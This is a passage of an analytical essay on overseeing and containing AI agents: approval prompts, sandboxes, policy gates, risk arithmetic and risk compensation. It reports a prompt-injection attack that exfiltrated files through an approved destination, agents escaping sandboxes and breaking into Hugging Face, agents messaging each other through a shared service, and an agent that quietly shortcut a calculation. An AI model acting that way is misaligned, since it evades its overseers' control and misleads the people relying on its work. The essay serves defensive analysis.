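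In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue against relying on a person in the loop. They say that effective oversight requires users to know what the system can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control how it works, and be able to intervene in time. Companies mostly supply the last of these, through pause buttons and approval prompts, because a prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. These controls are of little use to people who can't tell when to intervene.

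Recording everything doesn't solve this. Passi and Singh describe five agents that were asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Supervising an agent live is even harder, because the user has to interpret a log like this while the agent is still adding to it.

Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory gives a subtler case. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By luck that fly was close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted error, and someone approving the final result would have approved it. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

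Passi and Singh also argue that better agents can be harder to oversee, since people stop expecting failures. Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that supervising wears down the attention and expertise it requires. Passi co-wrote both works, so they are not fully independent. Mitchell and colleagues rely on older research on automation and on early studies of AI users, so their claim is plausible for agents but not yet well measured. It complicates Mitchell's earlier position that people should keep some control over agents, because formal control may not be enough.

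Neither work concludes that oversight is pointless. Passi and Singh write that it will always be necessary, but they object to making users responsible for systems that weren't designed for users to supervise. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the work of oversight by providing usable records and staff with the time and authority to stop a process.

People with the authority to stop an agent also need to know what other reviewers have found. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) argues that extra reviewers don't help unless someone puts their findings together, and discusses an OpenAI evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's security staff had noticed that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.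 When the agents' activity later disrupted the service, the people leading the response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the fault they had found, the evaluations resumed, and the agents set up another board.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move from approving towards watching. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports from Anthropic's usage data that new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Resilient Cyber reads this as a deliberate change of strategy, while The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses how small the increase is. As with approvals, we can't tell from the count how well the oversight works, because nobody knows how many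 turns needed an interruption or how many interruptions came in time.

### When approval works

Human approval is most likely to work when requests are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards for the same agent. The reviewer receives five requests under the first and hundreds under the second, with the malicious one late in the sequence. The second safeguard involves more oversight but has the worse result, because the reviewer has stopped reading by then.

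Sandboxing can make approval requests rarer because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits no longer need a person's consent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure measures interruptions and doesn't show how many of the missing prompts would have stopped something harmful. But having fewer prompts leaves people with more attention for the requests that remain.

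Reducing the number of prompts is not enough. In Yan's experiment, standing rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, yet participants let through more overreach. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then they approved most of what the agent asked for. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

The approver also has to understand the request. Anthropic considers prompts workable for programmers, who can usually read a command, but not for the office workers who use Claude Cowork. Even a programmer may have too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined, and in 31 of them the prompt was uninformative. For example, approving the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" permits whatever code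 the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it, because the harm can come from how it combines with earlier steps.

Competent reviewers aren't always careful either. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, but they had little reason to exaggerate this one. Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, and more than half the answers included limits, visibility or a way to undo the agent's actions.

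The ability to undo an action matters most when a person monitors an agent without approving each action, because they often interrupt only after the first mistake. It also reduces the harm from a careless approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable, so people know which requests need the most attention. An irreversible action needs approval beforehand from someone with the time and information to refuse it.

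The shop could meet these conditions fairly easily. Its policy gate could pay small refunds automatically and send only the larger ones, perhaps five on a normal day, to an employee who has no sales target. The request would show the order, any earlier refunds and the customer's photo, and the shop would hold the payment for a day so that a supervisor could cancel it.

Suppose ten false claims for $100 each then reach the employee in one day. If the employee catches 60% of them, as Yan's participants did with overreach, the shop loses about $400. An employee who catches only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would approve about $860 in false refunds, but the gate would stop payments at the daily cap of $500.

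## The objection that containment only renames the risk

A critic can accept that the gate limits the shop's losses to $500 a day and still object that containment only renames the risk. The model is unchanged, strangers can still deceive it, and the shop still loses money when they do. The shop used to call this problem an unreliable model and now calls it residual risk, meaning the harm that is still possible when every limit works as designed.

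The renaming objection can mean that containment changes nothing, that people must now trust the sandbox, the policy and whoever wrote them instead of the model, or only that an agent may still do harm through actions its limits permit. Judging any of these claims fairly requires comparing the same agent with and without the limits, while keeping its tools, accounts and attackers the same.

### A test for renaming

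Whether a risk has changed or only has a new name depends on what a risk is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition that they illustrated largely with nuclear power. An analyst asks what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet made up of a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole set:

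R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

This definition suggests that containment merely renames a risk if it leaves the possible harms, their probability, and their size unchanged. If containment changes any of these, it changes the risk, possibly for the worse.

Kaplan and Garrick also separate risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in the liner Queen Elizabeth. In a footnote they define a hazard as the set they use to define risk, without the probabilities. Much of the renaming objection is true of hazards. An attacker can deceive a model inside a sandbox as easily as outside it, and the worst outcome may still be possible if the sandbox fails. But the risk may still be lower, as it is for passengers on the liner.

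### The refund agent with and without its gate

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an attacker has a 5% chance each year of gaining control of the tool calls made by a shop's refund agent. Without a gate, the attacker drains the payment account and the shop loses $1,000,000. With the gate, the shop loses $500 a day for the 32 days it takes somebody to notice, or $16,000 in total. The gate fails 1% of the time, and then the shop loses the full $1,000,000.

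Without the gate, the expected loss is 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $50,000 a year. With it, the expected loss is:

0.05 × (0.99 × $16,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000) = $1,292

Kaplan and Garrick warn against reducing a risk to one number like this, because probability times consequence makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. The separate outcomes are more informative:

| Loss in one year | Chance without the gate | Chance with the gate |
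|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 95% |
| $16,000 | 0% | 4.95% |
| $1,000,000 | 5% | 0.05% |

A critic can point out that the top row is the same in both columns, so the gate has not made the agent any harder to subvert. The largest possible loss is also the same. But the chance of that loss has fallen from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000, which matters a great deal to a shop that such a loss would bankrupt.

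The example also shows when the objection would be true. Let q be the chance that the gate fails when an attacker has subverted the agent, C the loss when the gate holds, and L the loss without a gate. The share of the expected loss that the gate removes is:

(1 − q) × (1 − C/L)

With the shop's numbers this is 0.99 × 0.984, or about 97%. The chance of subversion does not appear in the formula. That is convenient, because nobody has a good estimate of it, and a shop can work out what proportion of the loss its gate removes without knowing how gullible its model is. (It still needs an estimate to know how many dollars remain.)

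The share is zero only if q is 1, so that the gate always fails when it matters, or if C equals L, so that the gate permits as much harm as the attacker could do anyway. It is close to zero when q or C is near those values. If the gate failed half the time, the expected loss would be $25,400. If it worked 99% of the time but still permitted $900,000 of harm, the expected loss would be $45,050, and it would be fair to say that the gate had only renamed the risk.

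### How close real systems come to no change

Some real arrangements are close to the second case. Snoeck's *Sandboxes Are Not Security* describes an agent that runs in a sandbox and holds valid credentials for a company's database. The agent can still delete the database, because the sandbox protects only the machine the agent runs on, and the database is elsewhere. Snoeck suggests testing whether the agent can call the service it holds a token for. If it can, the sandbox is irrelevant to that threat, however well built it is.

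This is the best argument that containment changes nothing, and it is correct for that one threat. The shop could run its agent in an excellent virtual machine and still lose the whole $1,000,000 through the payment service. However, Snoeck objects only to relying on isolation alone, calls sandboxes part of the answer, and recommends a gateway between the agent and the service, which is also containment. So a sandbox without a policy gate may only rename the risk, which remains in the payment account, but this objection does not apply to the gate.

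Other sandboxes may fail too often to deserve the name. *The Sandboxing Manifesto*, a statement from a company whose agents investigate faults in customers' systems, says the word "sandbox" has been "diluted until it guarantees nothing". It cites a benchmark that it acknowledges was run by a vendor, Edera. Agents got past Docker, a common tool for isolating programs that share one operating system, in roughly half of 18 escape scenarios. Isolation based on simulated hardware stopped all but one, which succeeded because of a misconfiguration. Even Docker held in about half the scenarios, so it did more than rename the risk, but an attacker who can try all 18 needs only one to work.

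AI Now comes closest to claiming that containment changes nothing. It predicts that common mitigations will fail against its attack, and it writes that more restrictive deployments, in which a hurried developer approves actions, lead to "the same risk vectors". A vector is a route by which harm arrives, and the harm can become rarer or smaller while the route stays open. The risk could therefore have fallen even if AI Now is right about the vectors.

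Willison accepts the critics' view of the model and recommends sandboxes because of it, since a sandbox doesn't require the model to resist attacks.

A more general objection is that the shop's arithmetic counts only the failures somebody thought of. Critics of a well-known reactor safety study made the same complaint about accidents missing from its list. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and suggest adding a category for all other scenarios, with a probability estimated from whatever evidence exists. But they reject the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because every alternative has unlisted scenarios too. Their argument is even stronger here because the alternative is the same agent without a gate, so most of the unforeseen ways to misuse it exist in both cases. The gate may also add a few failures, such as a fault that blocks every legitimate refund for a day, and those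 belong on the list too.

### When the gate fails together with the agent

The calculation should use the probability that the gate fails when an attacker has subverted the agent, which may be very different from the gate's ordinary failure rate.

Suppose the shop knows only that the gate fails in 1% of all years. If those failures have nothing to do with attacks, the estimate of $1,292 is right. At the other extreme, every failure might fall in a year when an attacker has subverted the agent. Such years are 5% of the total, so the gate would fail in 0.01/0.05, or 20%, of them. The expected loss would then be:

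0.05 × (0.80 × $16,000 + 0.20 × $1,000,000) = $10,640

This is eight times the first estimate, though still about a fifth of the loss without a gate. The expected loss can be higher still if the 1% comes from tests with no attacker. The email gate that ignored the "cc" field would have passed any number of tests with ordinary messages to one recipient, but an attacker who found the hole could have used it every time. If q reaches 1 this way, the expected loss is back to $50,000 and the objection is true.

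Failures tend to coincide when they have a common cause. For example, when one language model guards another, a text that deceives the guarded model may also deceive its guard. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different gates miss the same dangerous action. The test used 560 actions that a gate should have blocked, four language models acting as judges, and a set of 174 fixed rules that checked each action's text for patterns.

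If two gates err independently, the chance that both miss an action is the product of their miss rates. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%, so 1.4% should have got past both if their errors were independent. The actual figure was 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, the expected figure was 1.1%, but 5.2% got past both. Adding the second judge therefore halved the misses, while an independent judge would have cut them by about nine-tenths. Taking the judges from different companies made little difference.

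These results favour combining a model with fixed rules over combining it with another model. But Yang tested whether gates fail with each other, not whether they fail with the agent they guard, so applying the result to the refund agent is an extrapolation. Yang also stresses that no attacker adapted to the gates. The rules were not written for cloud services and similar systems, and in a set of actions involving these they missed 52.9% of what they should have stopped, so their independence is of little use there.

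Ordinary code can share mistakes too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts Knight and Leveson's test of programs that different people wrote to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. A shop that hires two contractors to write two refund gates may get the same mistake in both.

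Overlapping limits can still be worth having. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for layers of protection because no single safety technique guarantees enough safety. A pair of judges that misses 5.2% is better than one judge that misses 10.5%, but it would be a mistake to multiply the two judges' miss rates and report 1.1%.

### Trust in the specification

*The Sandboxing Manifesto* presents moving trust as a benefit of containment rather than a flaw, describing a sandbox as a way to replace "do I trust this agent?" with "do I trust this specification?"

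Research on policy gates is fairly open about what people have to trust instead of the model. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) considers, among other attackers, one who has fully compromised the model, so that it follows every malicious instruction. Against this attacker, its defence relies on the policy and the code around the model, as Bhattarai and Vu's does, and also on the channel through which people approve actions. The threat model excludes attacks that compromise any of these.

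*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) lists similar assumptions for FORGE, a system that checks each action against rules written in the logic language Datalog. The paper assumes that the policy faithfully represents what the user wants, so its guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. The system also has to supply the policy with true facts, such as which documents may have influenced an email, because a correct rule applied to a wrong fact gives a wrong answer.

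The critics are right that containment moves trust elsewhere. This is an improvement if what we now trust deserves it more than the model does, and there are good reasons to think it often does. An engineer can read a refund rule and find out what it permits, but nobody can yet do that with a model's billions of numerical weights. Fixed code is also easier to repair. Once somebody adds the missing "cc" field, that hole stays closed as long as nobody changes the code, whereas a model trained to resist one phrasing of an attack may still fail against another.

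There is some evidence from compilers that reducing how much of a system must be trusted makes it far more reliable, although the trusted parts can still fail. CompCert is a compiler with a mathematical proof that its translation preserves the meaning of a program. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), its users have found many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than in ordinary compilers. The bugs they did find were in the specification and in the parts that the proof assumes are correct, mostly in the last stage, which writes out the machine's instructions.

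The comparison makes policy gates look somewhat better than they are. Computer scientists can define a correct translation exactly, but no shop can define exactly which refunds it would want to pay. Agent policies also change often, and several people may edit them. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists some of the resulting faults, such as an old "always allow" setting that overrides a newer prohibition. It recommends checking prohibitions first and letting no later step overturn them, though it acknowledges that its own harness does not yet fully check them first.

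Someone also has to control who writes the policy. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that took advantage of code that ran before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a stranger's project that contained a settings file. Claude Code read the file at startup and ran a command from it before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. The stranger had in effect written part of the configuration. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore such files until the user accepts the folder.

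A policy can also be too strict. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports that people tend to write overly restrictive policies where the stakes are high, and a gate that refuses legitimate refunds harms customers too. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* argues that it is still better to start too strict, because an agent that lacks a permission stops and asks, which leaves a record, whereas people can loosen a boundary one reasonable exception at a time without noticing when it becomes useless. This seems right for security, although it assumes that whoever answers the agent's requests reads them.

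The gain shrinks if the new trusted parts include another language model. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents whose trusted base includes one model that filters incoming content and another that validates actions. For now, a user of such a system has moved some trust from one language model to two others. The paper lists its reliance on these models as a limitation, and makes it a priority either to reduce that reliance or to prove that the fixed checks would be enough without them.

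### Files that left through an approved destination

Anthropic's account of its own products contains a clear example of the third claim, that harm can come through what the limits permit. Someone outside the company reported a way to steal files from Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that runs code in a virtual machine. The machine could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work.

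The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had opened to the agent. The file contained hidden instructions and a credential for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" and yet the data was exfiltrated. The network check had allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list.

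Elsewhere in the article, Anthropic says that its network proxy failed. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the proxy enforced its rule correctly but the rule was too broad. Anthropic had thought of the approved list as a filter on destinations. It now thinks of each entry as granting capabilities, because allowing a destination gives the agent every function it can reach there. In this case, one of those functions stored files in anybody's account.

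The test for renaming gives different results for different kinds of theft. The approved list made no difference to theft through Anthropic's service, because an attacker could take the same files and was no less likely to succeed than if the machine had an open connection. The list did prevent theft by sending the files straight to an unapproved address. Asking whether a sandbox reduces "the risk" of an agent is therefore not very informative without naming the harm.

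Anthropic narrowed the rule by adding a check inside the virtual machine that passes a request to the company's service only if it carries the credential issued to that machine, so requests with the attacker's credential are rejected. The check has to be on the user's side because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's. The destination is still on the list, but the agent can no longer use it to put files in a stranger's account. Critics can fairly cite the case against anyone who assumes that a sandboxed agent is safe. It is weaker evidence that containment cannot work, since more precise containment closed the route.

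### Why email and payments stay risky

Narrower rules help less when the harmful action is nearly the same as the useful one. A programming agent can do most of its work on a copy of a project, and someone can test the result before it leaves the sandbox. An agent that answers customers or pays refunds is useful only once it sends a message or money. No sandbox around the agent can confine the effects after that, because they are in other people's inboxes and bank accounts.

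Palumbo and colleagues point out that a call to send an email is not malicious in itself. It may be safe if the text depends only on a public document, and unsafe if it depends on both a stranger's document and a confidential file. Their example rule blocks an email to an outsider if the email carries sensitive data and untrusted text has influenced it. They criticise sandboxes for banning all external email, and their rule is much better than that. But the rule concerns leaks, so it would permit an email that contains no secrets but falsely tells a supplier the shop has cancelled its order.

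*Sapien* (2026) gives an idea of how much harm can remain. Sapien is a policy engine, and its evaluation assumes that a hijacked agent can do anything the policy allows. One test used 212 attacks on tools that the user's task required. With policies for an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a simple list of permitted tools blocked 32.4% of the attacks and Sapien blocked 64.6%, so more than a third would still have succeeded against Sapien. Some exploited loose rules, such as one that specified a folder but not which file in it the agent could change. For others, telling a harmful call from a harmless one was "a semantic question" that no fixed rule could decide.

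Sapien's handling of email illustrates the difficulty. Forbidding the agent to send email made a task fail when an email asked for a reply, so Sapien instead postponed the decision and then allowed a reply only to the sender. This prevents the agent from forwarding the user's mail to a third party, but if the sender is the attacker, a reply may be enough for the attack to succeed.

The earlier argument about two identical delivery notes, one true and one false, applies to gates as well as models. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) proves more generally that if an agent receives the same information when an action is appropriate and when it is not, no policy can avoid both kinds of error. The theorem doesn't show that every deployment contains such a pair of cases, and a trusted source such as the shop's payment records can remove the problem. But the shop has no such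 source for checking a customer's claim that a lamp arrived broken.

The missing information can cause harm even without an attacker. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies well-meaning users whose requests look legitimate but break a rule because of a fact unavailable to the agent, such as the recipient's role or where a document came from. For example, an employee might ask an agent to send a salary file to a colleague who has just moved to another department. A gate connected to the staff directory could catch this if the directory is up to date.

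The critics are right that an agent with useful powers over email or money keeps much of its risk in any sandbox. But limits can make that risk much smaller, so they do more than rename it. This is easier with money than with email. A shop can cap the money its agent can move each day, but a limit of 20 emails a day doesn't restrict what any one email can do.

Even for monetary losses, the shop cannot reduce the permitted loss to zero and keep the agent useful. If honest customers are owed $400 on a busy day, a daily cap below $400 turns some of them away, and a cap of $400 lets an attacker who imitates them take that much. Lowering the cap from $500 to $400 would reduce the loss over 32 days from $16,000 to $12,800. Noticing the fraud after two days would reduce it to $1,000, even with the cap still at $500.

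Noticing sooner would reduce the shop's expected loss more than making the gate perfect. A gate that never failed would still leave an expected loss of 0.05 × $16,000, or $800 a year. Keeping the original gate, with its 1% failure rate, but noticing after two days would reduce the expected loss to about $550 a year, nearly all of it from the rare year in which the gate failed.

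## Whether the risk returns as agents gain access and ability

The shop's arithmetic compares a refund agent with and without a gate, holding everything else fixed. In practice, a shop whose gate works may let the agent handle more money, and next year's model will probably be more capable than this year's. A critic can therefore accept that containment lowers the risk today and still predict that the old risk will return. It could return because people respond to safeguards by widening access, or because more capable agents can more easily defeat an unchanged barrier.

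### What drivers did with seat belts

Risk compensation means taking on more exposure because a safeguard makes an activity seem safer. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts that the US government made seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other car safety features mandatory in the mid to late 1960s. The classic study of risk compensation, Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), found signs that drivers had taken more risks since then.

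In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls asking a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. The assistant could find no benefit. Accidents had become more common but less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) describes the conclusion differently, as a shift of harm from drivers to other people, with fewer deaths inside cars offset by more deaths outside them.

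Later estimates range from almost no offset to a complete one. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset but concluded that the engineering benefits appeared to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found an important offsetting effect but could not estimate it precisely.

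The strongest later result in Peltzman's favour comes from Winston, Maheshri and Mannering's *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (2006). They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State, some of whom switched to cars with airbags or antilock brakes, and found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries. They suggest that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. But only 16 of the 646 accidents in their original sample caused an evident injury or worse. Early government engineers had expected airbags to prevent about a fifth of injuries, and with so few cases the study could easily have missed an effect of that size.

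In contrast, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), a much larger study, used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes. It associated the federal standards with substantially fewer occupant deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. It also associated them with somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, whereas a shift of harm to people outside the car would have produced more. Peltzman now calls the 1975 work "primitive", and says critics accept the basic theory but dispute how large the response is in particular cases.

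Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021), in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used phone location data and found that Americans under mask orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and visited restaurants more. They could not tell whether transmission rose or fell overall. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found compensation that was "at best partial". It also distinguishes risk compensation from risk homeostasis, the stronger theory that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it. The prediction that safeguards will restore the old risk requires something close to homeostasis. The studies of cars and masks mostly support compensation, which may offset only part of the safety gain.

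### Access that Anthropic once ruled out

Anthropic has described what looks like risk compensation in its own use of Claude. In May 2026 it wrote that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. That access is now routine, and Anthropic says it has made its developers more productive. The company also says that better safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do "only grows". If failures became half as likely and twice as damaging, the expected loss would be unchanged. Anthropic does not give figures for either trend, so outsiders cannot tell whether the expected loss has risen or fallen.

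Anthropic also writes that a tight perimeter means "you can relax oversight", and offers a container in which Claude Code can run unattended. A developer who sets up the container and stops approving each action has replaced one safeguard with another. This is risk compensation, but the developer may lose little protection, since the testers in Anthropic's planted-command study caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven.

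Such an exchange can be sensible. In the model that Winston and colleagues use, an airbag makes fast driving less dangerous, so a driver can be safer, drive faster, or get some of both. Anthropic likewise argues that as agents do more of the work of a person or a team, going without them means giving up more.

The exchange is harder to defend when the harm falls on someone else. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that when a system can easily undo an agent's mistakes, the developer has less reason to prevent them. The developer gains the speed while other people suffer from the repeated failures. The paper proposes lowering an agent's reputation score each time the system has to reverse its work. It doesn't measure whether developers become less careful, but its argument complicates the case for making actions reversible. If the shop can cancel refunds for a day, staff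 may approve them with less care.

Anthropic's statement doesn't prove that safeguards caused the wider access. Claude also became more useful that year, so developers might have given it more access even without them. Access also doesn't always widen. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from release because it judged the possible damage too great, although it expected similarly capable models to become suitable for wider release as defences improved.

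*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) offers a less flattering explanation, using a theory from research on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, but each flight that returned safely made the next one easier to approve. People who normalize deviance accept more exposure because nothing terrible has happened yet, even if the safeguard has never faced a serious test, whereas risk compensation depends on their believing that the safeguard protects them.

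A short record without accidents is poor evidence of safety. Piccard (2011), in a *Book Review* of *Normal Accidents*, recounts that shuttle managers put the chance of disaster at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there would still be an 82% chance of 20 flights in a row without a disaster. Similarly, if no agent takes down an internal service for a year, Anthropic learns little about how likely such an outage is.

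If access jumps soon after a company adds a safeguard, compensation is the likelier explanation, whereas normalization is likelier if access rises gradually while the safeguards stay the same.

### A 39-fold expansion

In the refund example, the gate cut the expected loss from $50,000 a year to $1,292. The loss would return to $50,000 if the shop multiplied its exposure by about 39 (50,000/1,292), for example by running 39 such agents, each with its own million-dollar account and the same 5% chance that an attacker takes control.

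Even then, the shop's risk would differ from its original risk. The shop would have about two losses of $16,000 in a typical year, and if the gates fail independently, its chance of losing $1,000,000 would be about 2% a year instead of 5%. It would presumably also handle 39 times as many refunds, so its expected loss per refund would be 1/39 of what it was without a gate.

With a single agent, the gain is harder to cancel. If an attacker took control every year, the expected loss would rise only to $25,840. To cancel the gain by raising the daily cap, the shop would have to raise it from $500 to $31,250. At that cap, an attacker could take the full $1,000,000 in 32 days without defeating the gate.

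With a worse gate, much less expansion is enough to cancel the gain. If every gate failure falls in a year when an attacker controls the agent, the expected loss is $10,640, and a fivefold expansion more than cancels the gain. If the gate fails half the time, doubling the exposure cancels it.

The studies of cars are an uncertain guide to how far exposure will grow, because a company can copy an agent thousands of times in an afternoon, while a motorist can hardly drive 39 times as dangerously. The growth may also have little to do with companies feeling safe, since copies are cheap and useful.

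### Better agents against the same barrier

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026 the company's models got past controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was one of three outside researchers who investigated. Cotra told Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, that focusing solely on securing test environments is a "losing battle". A company can harden its sandboxes, Cotra argued, but its agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motivations they will try their hardest to find the remaining holes.

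The refund example had an outside attacker, whereas Cotra is concerned with an agent that itself works against the barrier. The arithmetic is similar, because greater ability raises the chance that an attempt to get past the gate succeeds. If that chance rose from 1% to 10%, the shop's expected loss would rise from $1,292 to $5,720. Expanding access about ninefold would then cancel the gain, down from 39-fold, so wider access and greater ability each increase the harm the other can do.

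Cotra's argument depends on the agents' motivations staying the same. Cotra wants AI companies, researchers and governments to develop minimum standards so that models no longer have a motive to cheat on tests. The argument is a good reason to combine barriers with other safeguards rather than abandon them. Anthropic observes that more capable models misread situations less often, which helps with safety, but are also better at getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

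One reply is that barriers can improve too, with help from the same models. OpenAI says it is building more isolated sandboxes and using its models to test their boundaries continuously against simulated attacks. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue*, the computer scientist James Mickens says his research group has published new software and hardware designs that make escapes harder. Defenders can inspect and repair their own code before an agent runs, but the agent can escape through any serious hole they miss.

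Some of the defences were not switched on, so Semafor was too harsh when it wrote in August 2026 that the idea of using AI to defend against AI had just had a real-world test and "came up short". OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but this estimate is probably too generous because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. The outside researchers also had to rely on AI agents to get through the evidence, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Sabin that the researchers did not believe that agent had deceived them but could not confirm this. Defenders who use AI to check a barrier need some reason to trust that AI.

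A better reply is that some harms require access the agent doesn't need, such as access to credentials, which can be kept outside the sandbox. The shop could keep only $2,000 in the account its agent pays from and have an employee refill it from an account the agent can't reach. An attacker who got past the gate would find no more than $2,000 there, however skilled they were.

This does not work if the agent can get out of the sandbox and reach the main account some other way. A busy day could also empty the agent's account and leave honest customers waiting. A shop under that pressure may put more money in, which brings back the first half of the objection.

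### Abandoning a technology or learning from its failures

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. According to Piccard, Perrow attributed this to two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, separate failures can combine in ways nobody expected. In a tightly coupled system, trouble in one part spreads to others before people can work out what is wrong. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are a consequence of the design, not because they are frequent. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four failures combined within 13 seconds, and the operators could not reasonably have known about any of them.

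A refund agent that waits a day before each payment is loosely coupled, because an employee has time to step in. An agent that can change many of a company's services within seconds is much closer to the systems Perrow described. Perrow also warned that safety devices can themselves cause failures. Anthropic's misuse classifier did so by diverting requests to an older model that attackers could hijack.

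Perrow judged technologies by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of the alternatives. Perrow argued that society should abandon those with high potential for catastrophe and cheap alternatives, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons. It should restrict others, such as some marine transport and DNA research, and tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants, mining and air traffic control. Perrow kept this view after the disaster in Japan, writing in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* (2011) that even good regulation and careful attention to warnings cannot rule out catastrophe, and asking whether some systems "should not be allowed to exist".

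Under Perrow's scheme, the refund agent clearly belongs with the technologies to tolerate and improve. An agent that makes safety decisions at a dam is a candidate for abandonment, because a mistake could kill many people and the alternative, engineers with conventional control software, already works. Perrow's theory therefore supports refusing some uses of agents, but not a general ban.

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, uses Perrow's phrase and reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It compares the July incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that got out of control and infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Within weeks the accident led to the founding of the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, and over the next 15 years specialists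 built a wider network for responding to attacks. The foundation argues that people should study such failures and build the capacity to respond, and it warns against reflexively prohibiting whole categories of experiments.

It also says Perrow did not consider that society might decide an accident costs less than redesigning the technology. That is unfair, because Perrow weighs the cost of alternatives and recommends tolerating many systems that have accidents. Perrow valued the lessons of failure too. He ends his book, in a passage reproduced in CAIDA's *normal accidents*, by calling catastrophes "warning signals", but he took some of them as signals to abandon a technology.

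The disagreement is about how bad the worst accident could be and whether smaller ones will come first. Learning from failure works well when the failures are survivable and people can find out what happened. The foundation calls the Morris worm "cheap" and says we do not have another two decades to build institutions. If the first serious accident might be a disaster, Perrow's approach is safer. *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson is more confident than Perrow that people can manage the same features.

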